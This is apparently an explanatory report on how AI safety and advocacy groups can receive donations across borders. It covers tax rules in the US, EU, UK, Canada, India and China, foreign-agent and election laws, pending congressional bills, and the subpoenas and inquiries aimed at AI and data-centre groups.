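The ten-week figure comes from National Philanthropic Trust's *International Grantmaking from a Donor-Advised Fund*, which also says that a determination typically lasts 12 to 18 months. Reusing one is cheaper. In 2021, NGOsource charged funders $250 for a determination already on file and $850 to renew an expired one, according to its *Guide to the Grantmaker Portal*.

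A $1,750 fee is 0.35% of a $500,000 grant but 17.5% of a $10,000 grant. Lackritz-Peltier suggests letting foundations give up to about $10,000 a year to a foreign charity with much lighter checks. American public charities that don't run donor-advised funds, such as the Future of Life Institute, can already fund a foreign group without either process, though they must still ensure that the money serves charitable purposes.

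### American lobbying limits abroad

American lobbying limits also cover lobbying of foreign legislatures. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 73-440* (1973) holds that "legislation" includes foreign laws. If the example group, which has a lobbying limit of $300,000, gives a Brussels association $50,000 to press the European Parliament for changes to the AI Act, the $50,000 counts toward the limit, as it would if the group spent it on lobbying Congress. A grant for lobbying the British Parliament would also count. A private foundation that earmarked a grant for either campaign would owe tax on it.

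A foundation can generally give unrestricted support to a foreign group that has an equivalency determination, and the group can decide for itself to spend some of the money on lobbying.

Advocacy abroad counts as lobbying only if the body making the decision is legislative, according to Alliance for Justice's *International Advocacy* (2024). The European Parliament and the Council of the EU pass laws together, so both should count as legislative. The European Commission is mainly an executive body, but it also drafts EU laws. Asking it to propose an amendment to the AI Act would therefore probably be lobbying, while advising it on how to enforce the Act would not.

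The status of United Nations bodies is less certain. Alliance for Justice says the General Assembly is likely a legislative body and the Security Council probably is too, but it classes the Secretariat as administrative. A campaign for a General Assembly resolution on AI would therefore probably count as lobbying, while a briefing for Secretariat staff would not. The IRS has also warned against treating every edict of an authoritarian government as legislation, so an American charity that proposed AI rules to officials in such a country might not be lobbying.

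### The Persche judgment

EU law gives donors more help, at least in principle. Hein Persche, a German taxpayer, gave goods worth about €18,000 to a retirement and children's home in Portugal. His tax office refused a deduction because the home was not in Germany.

The European Court of Justice ruled in January 2009 that a member state can't refuse a donor tax relief merely because the charity is in another member state. It must let the donor try to prove that the charity meets its own national conditions for relief. Each country can still set those conditions, so Germany did not have to accept Portugal's view of what counts as a charity.

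German courts have read the conditions strictly. In 2013 the Bundesfinanzhof refused a deduction for a gift to an Italian association connected with the Russian Orthodox Church. The association's statutes said that its remaining assets would go to a "non-business organisation", preferably one linked to the church. The judges found this too vague because such an organisation might use the money for purposes that German law doesn't recognise, according to PwC Deutschland's *Charitable donations in other EU/EEA countries only deductible* (2014).

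Germany's Federal Fiscal Court held in 2015 that tax offices may ask for the activity report that a foreign foundation has already filed with its own regulator (Bundesfinanzhof, *Spendenabzug bei Zuwendungen an eine im EU-/EWR-Ausland ansässige Stiftung*, 2015). In 2022 it overturned a ruling that had favoured an Austrian foundation whose statutes defined its charitable aims by reference to Austrian tax law. A charity's statutes are judged by German law wherever the charity is based, according to IWW's *Aktuelle Aspekte des BFH zur formellen Satzungsmäßigkeit und Vermögensbindung*.

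In late 2023 the tax court in Münster refused a deduction for a gift to an Italian charity that cares for children with cancer. Wolters Kluwer's *Cross-Border Donations under Siege* criticises the decision because the charity's statutes differed little from the German model. The statutes committed the charity exclusively to "purposes of social solidarity", while the model refers to exclusively and directly charitable purposes. The judges reasoned that foreign charities could adopt the German wording and that harmonising charity law was the EU's job.

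Germany requires a charity's work abroad either to support people who live in Germany or to be capable of improving Germany's reputation. According to IWW, the Münster court held in October 2023 that this condition breaches the free movement of capital because it mainly affects foreign charities.

Since January 2025, a foreign charity has also had to join a German register and issue receipts on the official German form. Wolters Kluwer notes that the application requires an online certificate and that the forms were not yet available in English in March 2025. The charity's purpose must also be on the German list of charitable purposes. A Dutch AI charity might go through this process for a large gift, but probably not for a €50 one.

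German donors generally get no deduction for direct gifts to organisations outside the EU and the European Economic Area, according to CMS's *Taxation of charity donations to EU public benefit organisations in Germany*. The Bundesfinanzhof has ruled on a gift to a Swiss organisation. Bund der Steuerzahler's *Spenden ins Ausland* (2026) reports that the donor must prove that the recipient meets German rules, and that the judges saw no conflict with EU law.

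### Grants from German, British and Canadian charities

A German charity can fund a foreign organisation more easily than a German donor can deduct a direct gift to one. According to CMS, the recipient needs a legal form comparable to a German one and must use the money for purposes that German law recognises, but it doesn't have to meet every condition for German charitable status. A German foundation can therefore fund an AI safety institute in London or Brussels without asking it to rewrite its statutes. The rules are stricter within Germany, where a private recipient normally needs charitable status.

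A German foundation that funds a group abroad has to prove how the group spent the money. If the foundation only passes on funds, its statutes must say so. It can also hire the foreign group as its agent, but then it has to direct the work. Tax audits of charities have become routine, and in the worst case a charity with poor records can lose its charitable status. *Transnational Giving* (Strachwitz, Schwager and Duhse, 2024) reports that smaller German charities avoid making grants abroad, so many donors can't find one willing to forward a gift.

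Britain extended its charity tax reliefs to charities elsewhere in the EU after the Persche ruling. After leaving the EU, it announced in March 2023 that only UK charities would qualify, and the last foreign charities lost the reliefs in April 2024. A British charity can still make grants abroad if it takes reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses the money for charitable purposes. Otherwise it can lose tax relief on an equal amount of its own income. The purposes must be charitable under British law, so an English foundation can't give unrestricted money to a Dutch group that exists to win an AI treaty, even if the group is a charity under Dutch law.

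Until 2022, a Canadian charity could generally give money only to "qualified donees", mostly other registered Canadian charities. To work with a foreign group, it had to direct and control the project as its own. Parliament then allowed "qualifying disbursements", which include grants to other organisations, in Canada or abroad. The charity must ensure that the recipient uses the money only for charitable activities that further the charity's own purpose, and keep records to show this.

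A Canadian foundation can now fund a Brussels institute's research on AI accidents without managing the researchers. But the foundation can lose its registration if it accepts a gift on condition that it pass the money to a group that isn't a qualified donee. A donor may suggest the institute, but the foundation must be free to refuse.

### Workarounds

A foreign charity that expects many gifts from one country can set up a sister charity there, which Americans call a "friends of" charity. A donor-advised fund can give to one without the extra checks and fees of a foreign grant, according to National Philanthropic Trust. In Germany, a foreign charity can set up a charitable company with at least €25,000 in share capital (Feldner and Fisher, *In good company*, 2025).

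The sister charity can't simply forward whatever it receives. The Treasury regulation in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* treats a foundation's grant as going to the intermediary only if the foundation hasn't earmarked it for a named recipient and no agreement lets the foundation choose the recipient. Similarly, individuals can deduct their gifts under American law only if the American charity controls how the money is used.

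Donors who give less often can use an intermediary that already serves many charities. CAF America checks foreign groups and makes grants to them through either of the two American processes. Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations, lets a French donor give to its French partner and get a French tax receipt. The network checks the recipient charity in another member country, then passes the money on. Intermediaries usually take a fee.

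A fiscal sponsor can help a foreign project that lacks charitable status. Three AI researchers in Nairobi could run their project under an American charity, which would approve spending and take responsibility for the work. American donors could deduct their gifts, but the researchers would give up some control, and the project's lobbying would count toward the sponsor's limit.

Two donors can also arrange a donation swap. Suppose a London donor wants to give £100,000 to an American AI charity, and an American donor wants to give the same amount to a British charity. The London donor gives to the British charity, and the American donor gives to the AI charity. If the London donor pays the top rate of tax, her gift costs her £55,000 after tax relief instead of £100,000. Each donor has to trust the other to pay, and a tax authority might question whether a gift made in return for another gift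 is really given freely.

### PauseAI's advice to donors

PauseAI lists the options for donors in 12 countries who want to support PauseAI Global, its Dutch charity. Much of the advice is sound, but some of it is incomplete or wrong:

| Donor's country | PauseAI's advice | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Give to PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3). Foundations and donor-advised funds can rely on an equivalency determination | Correct on gifts, but each funder needs its own current determination |
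| United Kingdom | Use the Charities Aid Foundation, because Gift Aid isn't available | Correct on Gift Aid, but the foundation can pay only for work that is charitable in Britain |
| Netherlands | Donors get full tax benefits | Mostly correct, though one-off gifts are deductible only between 1% and 10% of income |
| Germany | Direct gifts aren't deductible, so give through the association of German foundations | Direct gifts can qualify under strict conditions, and the association represents foundations but doesn't forward gifts |
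| France | Direct gifts aren't deductible, so use a French intermediary | Too strict, since French law allows relief for comparable charities elsewhere in the EU |
| Canada | Use a Canadian donor-advised fund | Correct, if the fund is free to refuse |
| Australia | Give through a charity endorsed to receive deductible gifts | Correct, but ordinary registration as a charity isn't enough |
| Norway, Sweden, Spain, Italy and Belgium | Only gifts to nationally approved organisations qualify | A reasonable guide in practice, but European law entitles foreign charities to show that they meet the national conditions |

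NGOsource's *About* warns that a determination "on file" was made for a specific funder and period, and that its badge doesn't represent a valid determination. Having a determination on file makes the next funder's request cheaper and simpler. American law generally doesn't treat a call for a treaty as lobbying until negotiations begin, so a group campaigning for one could pass a test that limits lobbying.

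PauseAI suggests that Americans who would rather support the Dutch charity state this as a "non-binding preference" in a message to PauseAI US. Because the preference is non-binding, PauseAI US keeps control of the money, as American law requires. If PauseAI US promised to forward every such gift, donors could lose their deductions.

A German who pays income tax at 42% and gives €10,000 directly to PauseAI Global would probably get no tax relief. If a German intermediary accepted the gift and took a 5% fee, she would pay €5,800 after tax relief and PauseAI would receive €9,500. But the intermediary would have to show its tax office that the money served a charitable purpose listed in German law. It could do this more easily for a course on AI risk than for a campaign to stop AI development.

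## Which laws restrict advocacy paid for from abroad?

In the United States and most of Europe, an AI charity may take a grant from a foreign foundation and spend some of it on advocacy. The charity may have to register as a foreign agent if the foundation directs the work, and American law bars it from using the money in elections. India and China are much stricter, and a group there usually needs official approval before it can receive foreign money.

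### The Foreign Agents Registration Act

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to counter foreign propaganda. The Act requires the agent of a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose its work, but it doesn't ban advocacy. According to ICNL (2026), a legal organisation that supports nonprofits, foreign principals include foreign charities and foundations as well as governments.

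Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a group is an agent if it acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. A group is also an agent if it acts for someone whom a foreign principal finances "in major part", a phrase Congress never defined. An agent must register if it carries out certain activities in the United States, including trying to influence the public about American policy. FARA therefore covers much more than tax law's definition of lobbying.

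Suppose a London foundation gives the example group $500,000 for research on licensing frontier models. If the group designed the project and the foundation doesn't direct the work, the group probably doesn't have to register. If the foundation asks the group to press ten senators for an amendment, the group is acting at a foreign principal's request and must register unless an exemption applies.

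The easiest exemption from the Foreign Agents Registration Act to prove is for groups that have registered their work for the foreign principal under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the ordinary federal lobbying law. It doesn't apply if the principal is a foreign government or political party, so it wouldn't cover lobbying for the UK's AI Security Institute. Another exemption covers academic and scientific work, but under Justice Department regulations, anyone engaged in political activities can't use it. It could cover a paper on how to test AI models, but not a campaign to make the tests compulsory.

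Nonprofits rely most on an exemption for activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". In March 2024 the Justice Department applied it to an American nonprofit that had a grant from a foreign nonprofit. The work furthered the American group's own objectives, the funder had no significant influence over it, and no foreign government directed it or stood to benefit directly. In June 2025 the department also applied the exemption to a nonprofit whose director a foreign entity could appoint.

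These opinions don't bind the department in other cases, and Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* reports that the department still reads the exemption narrowly. According to the law firm, the department also believes a group can become a foreign entity's agent by paying out money on its behalf. An American charity that distributes a British foundation's money to AI groups should therefore keep control of who gets it.

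Registering costs $305, and so does each update, due every six months. Anything a think tank distributes for the foreign principal must carry a conspicuous notice of that fact, and this label may harm the think tank more than the fee does. Wilfully breaking the law can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, though ICNL notes that prosecutions of nonprofits have historically been rare.

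Enforcement policy has changed direction since the start of 2025. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage. That September President Trump told terrorism task forces to investigate nongovernmental organisations with close foreign ties for possible violations, and a year later the Justice Department asked the public to report unregistered agents. The department also plans new regulations with wider exemptions for companies and law firms, but has set no date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

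In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)).

### Elections and state laws

US federal law bans foreign nationals from giving or spending money in federal, state and local elections. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), reasoning that a country may exclude foreign citizens from "activities of democratic self-government" (quoted in Martinez, 2026, *Practical and Constitutional Considerations on Pending Proposals Targeting Alleged Foreign Election Interference*). The ruling left foreign nationals free to speak about political issues.

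Permanent residents may give to campaigns, but people on temporary visas may not. An Indian engineer on a temporary visa at an AI company in San Francisco therefore can't donate to a super PAC, but she can donate to a 501(c)(4) that spends the money on lobbying for an AI bill.

The federal ban doesn't clearly cover ballot measures. In July 2026 the House unanimously passed H.R. 3535, which would restrict foreign money in state and local ballot measures, according to Ballot Access News' *U.S. House Passes Bill* (2026). Ohio and Kansas have passed their own bans.

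Other states regulate the groups that receive the money. Steptoe describes three of these laws:

| State | Who is covered | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Charities registered to raise money in the state | Bans gifts from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela (under Nicolás Maduro), with fines of up to $10,000 |
| Arkansas | Politically active groups that received anything of value from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in the past five years | Requires them to register with the state |
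| Connecticut | 501(c)(4)s with at least 20% of their income from foreign owners | Bans them from spending on candidates or ballot measures |

A British foundation's grant wouldn't trigger the Florida or Arkansas law. But the Florida ban applies wherever a charity accepts the gift, so a group that raises money in Florida would have to refuse a donation from the Chinese government even for a conference in California. The Arkansas law counts influencing a public official as political activity, so a group could have to register even if it does no election work.

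### Three bills in Congress

On July 22, 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, approved three bills on foreign money and fiscal sponsorship. None has become law.

H.R. 9772 would require tax-exempt groups to report the total gifts they receive from foreign nationals each year, with separate figures for countries of concern such as China and Russia. It would apply to groups with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization transparency* (2026). The example group has a budget of $3 million, so it would have to comply.

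A charity can't easily tell which of its donors are foreign. Martinez points out that an address isn't enough, because many Americans live abroad. In practice, a charity would have to ask all its donors about their citizenship, and it couldn't ask anonymous ones. The Council on Foundations suggests limiting the requirement to substantial gifts and keeping the details out of the public version of the tax return (Council on Foundations' *July 22, 2026 Markup of Legislation Impacting Charitable Organizations* (2026)).

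H.R. 9721 would require fiscal sponsors to disclose each project's parties, dates, funding and activities, and to name the officer responsible. If a sponsor passed on money it had collected for a named recipient without tax-exempt status, and failed to exercise "discretion and control" over that money, it would owe a 20% tax on the amount, and more if it didn't correct the problem. Donors could lose their deductions, and a manager who knowingly took part could owe a 5% tax.

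This bill would affect the three Nairobi researchers in the previous section through their American sponsor, which might charge them more, check their spending more closely or decide that such a small project wasn't worth the risk. Independent Sector (2026), which represents American nonprofits and foundations, objects that the tax code has never defined fiscal sponsorship and that the bill sets no minimum size for a project. The bill leaves the Treasury to define "discretion and control".

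H.R. 9771 would have the largest effect on AI advocacy. It would tax a group that gives money to a "political entity" within two years of receiving anything from a foreign national. Political entities include super PACs, other political committees and every 501(c)(4), whether or not it takes part in elections. Foreign nationals include foreign foundations, foreign companies, and individuals who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9771* (2026).

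### An AI charity with one foreign donor

Suppose H.R. 9771 is in force, and the Indian engineer gives the example group $100. Three months later the group, a charity, gives its sister 501(c)(4) $20,000 to lobby for an AI bill. Under present law, the $20,000 would count toward the charity's $300,000 lobbying limit and cost nothing more. Under the bill, the charity would owe $60,000, and further grants within two years of the engineer's gift would cost more:

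| Grant of $20,000 | Tax | Penalty | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Second | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Third | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000, and the charity loses its tax exemption for two years |

Because of a $100 gift, the charity would owe $220,000 on grants of $60,000. In the text that the committee approved, the bill's size thresholds, which match those in H.R. 9772, limit only the penalty (House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9771* (2026)). A smaller charity would still owe the tax and could still lose its exemption, although EY describes the whole bill as applying only to groups above the thresholds.

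Restricting the grant to research wouldn't help, because the bill makes no exception for charitable work. Returning the $100 after discovering the mistake wouldn't help either. The charity could protect itself by asking donors their nationality, since it may rely on their answers unless it knows or should know they are false.

The two organisations could also avoid the tax by changing how they are funded. The charity could do the lobbying itself, up to its limit, and American donors could give directly to the 501(c)(4). The engineer could also give to the 501(c)(4), which could lobby with her money but would then owe the tax if it gave to a super PAC or another 501(c)(4) in the next two years. Sharing staff would also become riskier, because a charity that paid too much of a shared salary might be making a contribution to the 501(c)(4).

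The problem would be bigger for donor-advised funds, because the charity that runs them may have thousands of donors, and a foreign gift into any one account would make grants to 501(c)(4)s from every account taxable.

### The arguments over H.R. 9771

The bill's supporters point to Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability* (2026) reports that he has given more than $280 million to tax-exempt organisations, and that the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a 501(c)(4) it links to him, gave nearly $31 million to political committees in the 2024 election cycle. Even if none of the $31 million came directly from Wyss, his gifts could pay for the fund's other work and free American donors' money for elections.

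This is a good argument for restricting a 501(c)(4) that takes foreign money and funds a super PAC. It also explains why the committee included gifts to 501(c)(4)s, since a group could otherwise send the money through one first. A failed 2024 forerunner of the bill covered only gifts to political committees but had an eight-year lookback period, according to Citizens Count's *H R 8314 (2024)*.

The argument for the tax is much weaker when a charity's sister group only lobbies. Independent Sector takes no position on the bill's basic idea but "strenuously" objects to including every 501(c)(4). It warns that a charity with one foreign gift couldn't contribute to a lobbying coalition, since many coalitions are 501(c)(4)s. The tax also doesn't depend on the amount of foreign money. Congress could address the sponsors' concern more precisely by taxing a grant only up to the value of the foreign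 gifts, or only if the recipient spends money on elections.

Martinez, who works for a taxpayers' group, argues that the Federal Election Commission already has the job of policing election money and that the IRS is bad at judging political activity. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the bill to raise less than $500,000 over ten years. The example charity would owe more than that on a single $200,000 grant, so the committee apparently expects almost no one to pay. Groups would instead refuse foreign gifts or stop funding 501(c)(4)s.

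### Prospects as this Congress ends

Every Republican on the committee supported the bills and every Democrat opposed them, according to Independent Sector. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance, so these would need Democratic support. The committee sent H.R. 9771 to the full House on August 27 (U.S. Congress' *Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act of 2026* (2026)), but Congress also has to agree on government funding by December 11 (Lee 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January.

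Some of the disclosure rules may take effect anyway. The Treasury announced in April that the IRS would revise its annual return for nonprofits to collect clearer information on fiscal sponsorship, according to GCN's *Four Bills, One Direction*. Democrats also want tighter limits on foreign election money, and dozens of them have sponsored a bill that would amend election law instead of the tax code (U.S. Congress' *Get Foreign Money Out of United States Elections Act*). That approach would pose less risk to an AI group that only lobbies.

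### The European Union and Hungary

In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. Anyone who provides such lobbying as a service would have to join a national register and disclose the client, the aims and the payment. A consultancy that the British government hired to seek changes to the AI Act would have to register. A Brussels institute with a general research grant from the same government normally wouldn't have to, as long as the grant didn't depend on lobbying. Money from a private American foundation would fall outside the directive unless the foundation was acting for a government.

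More than 200 civil society groups opposed the plan before the Commission published it, fearing that governments would use such registers to stigmatise their critics. The draft limits penalties to administrative fines, so a national authority couldn't use it to close down an AI group.

A 2017 Hungarian law required associations and foundations to register once their foreign support reached 7.2 million forints a year (then a little over €20,000). Registered groups had to call themselves an "organisation supported from abroad" on their websites and publications and disclose their larger donors. A court could dissolve a group that refused to comply.

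In June 2020, the European Court of Justice ruled that a Hungarian law on foreign funding restricted the free movement of capital and violated the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of association. The court accepted that a state may want to know who funds groups with great influence over public life. But the Hungarian law treated all foreign money as suspect, even when the recipient had little influence.

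An EU country therefore can't require every AI group with a foreign grant to label itself as foreign-funded. The judgment doesn't rule out narrower disclosure rules. Hungary repealed the law in 2021 but created a Sovereignty Protection Office in 2023 to investigate foreign influence, and the Commission took Hungary to court again.

### Ireland's limits on political donations

Irish election law restricts foreign donations even when no election is near. Under the Electoral Act 1997, as amended in 2001, "political purposes" include campaigning for a particular outcome on a government policy. A group that accepts more than €100 from a donor for such a campaign becomes a "third party" and must register. It can't take more than €2,500 a year from any one donor for political purposes. It also can't take such money from foreigners living outside the island of Ireland, or from organisations that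 run none of their main activities from an office there.

A Dublin AI group couldn't accept €5,000 from a Californian foundation to campaign for an Irish law on frontier models, but it could accept the same amount for research. An Irish citizen living in New York could give the campaign €2,500.

In 2017 Ireland's ethics regulator told Amnesty International Ireland to return €137,000 that George Soros's Open Society Foundations had given it for work on abortion law. Amnesty refused and went to court. In 2018 the regulator conceded that its procedure had been flawed, and the High Court quashed the decision, but the law did not change. A group that receives a grant for both research and campaigning still has to decide which part is political.

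### The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

The British scheme, which began in July 2025, concerns foreign powers, meaning governments, their agencies and ruling parties. Anyone a foreign power directs to influence British politics must register the arrangement within 28 days. Private foundations aren't foreign powers, so a British AI group doesn't have to register a grant from Good Ventures, even one that pays for lobbying MPs.

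Foreign government money doesn't automatically require registration either. If an American agency funded a London institute's research and left it to reach its own conclusions, the institute wouldn't have to register, because the agency wouldn't be directing its work. If the agency told the institute to persuade ministers to drop an AI bill, the institute would have to register and could face prosecution if it didn't.

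Britain's registration scheme has tougher rules for Russia and Iran, which the government has placed on an "enhanced" tier. Almost any activity in Britain at their direction, including research, requires registration, and breaking the rules can bring up to five years in prison. China was not on that tier when the scheme began, so a British laboratory working with a Chinese state institute on AI safety would have to register only if the institute directed it to exert political influence.

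### India

India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act 2010 requires a nonprofit to register with the Home Ministry before taking foreign donations. To register, a nonprofit normally needs to be at least three years old and to have spent at least 1.5 million rupees (less than $20,000) on its main work during that time. A newer group can ask for permission to accept a particular grant. Registration lasts five years, and losing it cuts off all foreign donations.

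In 2020, India amended its Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act to tighten the rules on using money from abroad. A group must receive the money through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, may spend no more than 20% of it on administration, and can't pass any of it to another organisation. An American foundation therefore can't give one large grant to an Indian charity to share among several small AI groups. It has to fund each group directly, and each needs its own registration or permission to receive foreign money.

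The Act also bars political organisations from taking foreign money. In 2020 the Supreme Court limited this rule to groups involved in active or party politics, so an AI group may still use foreign money to recommend a law. But the ministry still has wide discretion to object. In January 2024 it cancelled the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, a prominent think tank, partly because of its publications on current affairs, which the ministry treated as news. An AI policy group that comments on new bills every week could face a similar complaint.

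Ordinary commercial fees don't count as foreign contributions. So a foreign foundation could pay an Indian consultancy for a study of AI regulation, if the study was a genuine purchase at a normal price.

### China

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, in force since 2017, puts the police in charge of regulating them. A foreign foundation or think tank can open a representative office if an approved Chinese body agrees to supervise it and the police register it. For a temporary project, it needs a Chinese partner, such as a university, which must notify the police at least 15 days in advance. The law also covers groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

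China's law on foreign groups bans them from carrying out or funding political activities but doesn't define the term. They can't raise money in mainland China, and Chinese groups can't accept their money for projects that bypass the law's procedures. An American foundation might fund a Beijing university's workshop on testing AI models, but it couldn't safely pay Chinese activists to campaign for a pause in AI development.

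Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals and scientific research institutes follow separate rules, so a foreign and a Chinese university can study AI safety together without going through the police procedure. This makes technical research much easier to fund than policy work by an independent group.

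## Who has challenged the status and funding of groups in the AI debate?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of the IRS trying to revoke an AI safety group's tax status. An audit could be under way without the public knowing, because section 6103 of the tax code keeps taxpayers' information confidential. However, OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand the names of its critics' funders, and House Republicans asked the IRS to examine groups that oppose data centres. Administration officials have also attacked the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety.

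### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. OpenAI responded with claims that Musk was harassing it. In 2025 its lawyers used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) lists the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, Ekō and the Future of Life Institute among them. In American federal courts, lawyers can issue subpoenas without a judge's prior approval, even to people outside the case.

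Encode had only three full-time employees, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). It had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted the nine requests. Six concerned Musk, Meta or bids to buy OpenAI, and two of those six also covered the Future of Life Institute. The other three went further and asked for:

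- the name of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates
- every document about OpenAI's governance or structure
- every document about SB 53, which California's legislators were still debating

Tax law generally lets groups like Encode keep their donors' names private. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma. He wrote that it amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

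Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial rivals. He found it odd that a safety group whose funding was not fully public had sided with Musk. He also said lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

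OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, since it had accused him of harassment. But it gave little evidence that he was behind the groups. It suspected one of them, CANI, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, though the couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street.

Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Three of the other groups had filed no brief and had publicly criticised Musk. The request for every document about SB 53 is especially hard to explain as an inquiry into Musk.

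Encode objected and handed over nothing, saying it had no money from Musk. OpenAI could have asked the court to enforce the subpoena, but Calvin said the company never replied. Kwon later wrote that discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of a lawsuit, had closed. In August, a magistrate judge had ruled that OpenAI must wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's bid for the company and Meta's role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

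The subpoenas still did some harm. Johnston told Landymore, for *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, that insurance brokers had refused to insure The Midas Project because of the news coverage. Johnston said that making a group uninsurable was another way to limit its speech. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own nonprofit commission, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised them publicly.

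SB 53 became law that September, and OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has not shown publicly that Musk funded Encode or The Midas Project.

### The data-centre inquiries

In 2026 Republicans in Congress began to argue that China was encouraging American opposition to data centres. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* lists the main steps:

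| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Wrote to the FBI director and the president's science advisers about foreign campaigns against AI infrastructure |
| June 10 | Senator Tom Cotton | Asked the Justice Department to investigate |
| July 21 | House Ways and Means Committee | Subpoenaed BreakThrough News, the Tricontinental Institute and The People's Forum for records of foreign funding |
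| September 10 | House Science Committee | Asked the Sierra Club, 350.org and others about foreign funders and whether they had to register as foreign agents |
| September 23 | Ways and Means and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Asked the IRS to investigate groups with alleged Chinese links |
| October 13 | Ways and Means | Wrote again to the three groups it had subpoenaed, apparently threatening to make their staff testify |

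A committee can demand documents to help it write laws, but it can't revoke a tax exemption. Ways and Means told the three groups it was studying whether the tax rules adequately account for foreign influence, which is also the subject of the bills it approved in July. The committee rejected the groups' legal objections to its demands.

Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, said his committee had traced Chinese money to nonprofits that organise protests against data centres. He wanted the Treasury to revoke their tax exemptions, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. He has singled out one donor, Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai. If Singham is still a US citizen, even H.R. 9771 would not treat his personal gifts as foreign.

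In the September letter, Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt groups in an influence campaign against American AI (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). They cited reports by OpenAI, which needs data centres for its business, and by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank. They also said the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which they link to Singham, had led campaigns against data centres.

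According to Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the two reports the Republicans cited in their June letter did not establish that foreign governments had coordinated with particular American campaigns. The reports described funding relationships, similar messages and a perceived shared ideology.

Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for bans on new data centres, called the claims "disingenuous attacks" and said people were angry about energy bills, water use and pollution. About seven in ten Americans oppose data centres near their homes, according to a Gallup poll reported by NOTUS. A few news sites and activist groups are unlikely to have caused all this opposition. President Trump said in June that he wasn't worried about Chinese funding of the movement.

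A charity wouldn't normally lose its tax exemption just for taking foreign money, because federal tax law lets charities accept gifts from abroad. Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the IRS would probably have to link the groups to terrorism to revoke their exemptions. That may overstate what the IRS would need, since a charity can also lose its status for excessive lobbying or any election campaigning, though Smith's main complaint was about foreign influence.

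ICNL's list, last updated on November 2, mentions no revocation resulting from these inquiries. Its entries from June to October don't name any AI safety group as a target. Senator Cruz did write a letter about an AI group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2024, but he asked about registration as a foreign agent, not tax status.

### The Treasury's reported plans

On August 27, 2026, the New York Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for action against left-wing charities (Franey, 2026, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*). The article named the Council on American-Islamic Relations, George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, none of which works mainly on AI. The plan drew partly on a 2025 presidential order about nonprofits with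 a "substantial illegal purpose".

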